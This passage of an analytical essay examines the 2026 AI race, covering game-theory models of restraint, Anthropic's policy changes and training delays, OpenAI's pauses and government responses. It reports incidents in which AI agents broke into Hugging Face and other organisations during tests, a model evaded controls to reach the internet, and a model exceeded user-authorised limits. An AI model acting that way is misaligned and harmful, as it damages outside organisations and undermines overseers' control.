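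If two companies adopted OpenAI's clause and kept to it, neither could lower its safeguards below the other's, so neither would start cutting them. But if a third company had no such clause, the other two could lower their safeguards to just above its level, and the least careful developer would set the standard for everyone. The condition about overall risk might not prevent this, because releasing another dangerous system seems to matter less when one is already out.

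These clauses fit a stag hunt better than a prisoner's dilemma, since they promise care as long as rivals are careful too. But a company could publish such a clause for its reputation and quietly break it, so the text is weak evidence of how the company would act.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the company's pledge to pause development if it didn't have adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. According to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*, Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for AI regulation, told Axios that the race might not have escalated if AI companies had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

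The new rule resembles the equilibrium of the 2013 model, where a leader takes precautions only in proportion to its lead. The rule also makes a pause unlikely. Amodei says leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and if a few months doesn't count as a significant lead, the condition for pausing would hardly ever be met.

In June, Anthropic discussed a joint pause by every leading laboratory. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) reports the company's explanation that a lone pause "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation it wanted. Fudan University's account of a report on such a joint pause adds that laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, with effective verification.

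### From the July letter to the September essay

In an open letter in July 2026, employees of AI companies called for a coordinated slowdown in AI development. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic confirmed that some of its senior leaders and many of its staff had signed.

In the same month, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached outside organisations during misconfigured tests. Four announcements of restraint followed before the end of the year.

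| Announced | Company | What it held back | Duration | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for models close to release | Two weeks | The Hugging Face attack |
| August | Anthropic | Its riskier training environments and outside hacking tests | Several weeks | Breaches by its own agents |
| September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Until it had more safeguards | A model evaded controls to reach the internet |
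| November | Anthropic | Initial training of its next model | At least six weeks | No incident, according to Amodei |

In late September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the public release, planned for October, of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within the limits its users had authorised.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit that works on AI standards, told Fortune that the first changes were a good start. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of case-by-case decisions, and thought the companies still lacked serious preventative controls.

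In 2023, Amodei thought a slowdown made little sense because researchers could not learn much about the dangers of strong models from the weak ones of the time. In his first pacing essay, published on 12 September, he gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face attack had shown agents pursuing targets nobody had assigned them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

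He proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators employee-level access, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. He explained that "pacing" didn't mean halting training or technical progress.

Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that within nine hours the four biggest laboratories had all endorsed a slower pace. In reply, Altman promised to bring in evaluators too, and Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither accepted the whole plan.

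Musk soon added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities would make restraint harder in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a long delay before rivals see a new AI system can stop firms from pacing themselves.

Evaluators could shorten that lag, but thezvi reports that the laboratories haven't given them the full access an employee has, partly to protect intellectual property. Arms inspectors face the same difficulty.

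Competition law is another obstacle, because authorities might treat an agreement among rivals to slow down as a cartel. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* reports that OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. The headline of ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) continues, "Putting it into practice is harder".

### Anthropic's six weeks

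Anthropic delayed its next model alone and without citing an incident. It moved the start of pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, from November to January. Amodei wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) from theft and to improve its alignment. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* reports that the company had moved dozens of employees to security and safety work and was moving over 100 more. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

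Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial in a race". He estimates that American companies lead the main Chinese ones by 6 to 12 months at most, so the delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. If Anthropic's lead over its nearest American rival is three months, the delay would use up almost half of it.

Anthropic's six-week delay looks smaller next to its speed of development. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR, which evaluates Anthropic from the inside, estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. A company that works at double speed for 46 weeks and stops completely for six still makes about 77 percent more progress than it did the year before. Anthropic, however, continued smaller research runs, which made up for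 part of the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

Anthropic also adopted a waiting period. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model to make later models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Amodei wants a law requiring every leading developer to wait much longer, initially about 60 to 90 days.

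Outsiders can't check much of this. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* observes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public. This is the best corroboration, because a false statement there would carry legal risk. In the prospectus, Anthropic listed the delay among the risks to investors and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. Meanwhile the company kept releasing products, including two new models on 9 November.

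In a statement on the same day, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to show they have adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. It suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. The company wrote that it had paused in September "at a real competitive cost", without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. In the climate experiments, people cooperated much better when they knew where the danger began, so an agreed measure of capability could help. Perplexity may not yet be suitable, since OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories calculate it differently.

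These delays could have only a limited effect on their own. In Gan's calibrated model, even a far deeper cut by one laboratory achieves less than a third of what a common rule would.

### What the governments did

Governments have been less willing than companies to treat speed as the problem. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. That reaction is understandable because the proposal would keep restrictions on the chips China can buy.

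Both governments nevertheless took some steps within weeks. After Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September that the two countries would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and begin a dialogue on advanced AI. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord calls for safety controls and audits, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

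Neither step commits anyone to slow down. The incident channel could still matter, because in the two-player games a worried government has a selfish reason to show its rival evidence of danger. But a government that reports its accidents may also reveal how advanced its systems are, and Tan expects this to become destabilising near the end of a race. So far, the two governments' conduct fits a race in which each accepts that accidents are possible but thinks losing would be worse.

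### Fear of catastrophe, or the company's own costs

In May 2023, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested an agreed annual limit on the growth of AI capability. Eight days later, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed the extinction statement. Full-speed development continued for more than three years, until the companies slowed down in August 2026. The broad belief in the risk was already there in 2023, so it can't by itself explain the slowdown.

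The costs to each company did change that summer. A company whose agents break into other firms faces angry customers and possible lawsuits. In early September, Axios reported that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, and on 30 September an official confirmed to Reuters that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the whole industry. The company itself bears these losses, so they deter it whatever its rivals do. OpenAI's decision to shelve a model that overstepped its instructions would make sense even for a company unconcerned about extinction, because customers don't want such a product.

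However, an incident is also evidence about the risk. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei wrote that much stronger action might eventually be justified, but only with better evidence of imminent, concrete danger. In September he said he had that evidence. On this account, he always believed that AI could be catastrophic, and he learned in the summer that the danger was close. Pauses after incidents are as consistent with this account as with fear of lawsuits, so the sequence of events alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

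Pauses that were not prompted by an incident are more informative. In *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2025), Amodei said that Anthropic had held back its first Claude model for about six months over safety doubts. He also says that it held back a model called Mythos from February to June 2026 and probably lost much of a lead of several months. Together with the November delay, these are the best evidence that belief in the risk partly explains why developers pause. But the evidence rests mostly on Amodei's own account, and Anthropic also had a commercial reason for the November delay, since model weights are among its most valuable assets and it would be the first victim if they were stolen.

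Another explanation involves neither fear. New models cost more and more to train, and Semafor editor Reed Albergotti argues, in remarks reported by UA.News, that slowing down would help the laboratories financially. Gan's racing labs would also earn more under a common rule, so a company can endorse a joint slowdown to raise its profits. Jensen Huang, who disagrees with Amodei and Altman about the need to slow down, also has a financial interest in avoiding a slowdown, because his company, Nvidia, sells the chips. The profit motive explains the September endorsements better than it explains a company slowing down while its rivals don't.

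Anthropic's share price doesn't help distinguish between the explanations. The shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, but they also joined a major index that day, which forced some funds to buy them. The rise therefore may not mean that investors thought the delay was harmless to the company.

Better evidence would come from companies whose leaders hold similar beliefs but whose incidents differ. Daily Sabah reports that Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI have all disclosed that models under test did things their developers had not planned or had prohibited. If the companies with the worst incidents slowed down most, whatever their leaders thought about extinction, that would suggest companies slow down to avoid harm to themselves, whereas slowing in line with leaders' estimates of the danger would suggest they act on their beliefs. Testing this would require records of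 how fast each company was moving before and after its incidents, which only the companies and perhaps their embedded evaluators have.

Another test would be whether a company sped up again if Congress protected companies from lawsuits as long as they met certain standards. A company that had slowed mainly to avoid liability would do so. Amodei opposes such protection and wants companies to remain responsible for harm they cause through lack of reasonable care, which suggests that being sued is not his main fear. This evidence isn't conclusive, because critics accuse Anthropic of seeking rules that would burden its competitors more.

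Internal documents could show what people said when they made the decision. If the October minutes recorded discussion of stolen weights and the coming share sale but not of catastrophe, the public explanation would look much weaker. Investigators with legal powers may eventually see such records, but outsiders can't for now.

The second half of 2026 would still be a small sample. The companies didn't act independently, since Altman answered Amodei within hours and both published again on the same day in November. The pauses lasted weeks, while the model that Fudenberg and Koh use for restraint requires firms to keep pace for years, including after a rival has caught up. Nobody yet knows how any of these companies behaves when restraint means losing the lead. If a competitor releases a clearly better model before January while Anthropic's security work is unfinished, Anthropic will have to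 choose between extending the delay, as Amodei has promised, and starting to train.
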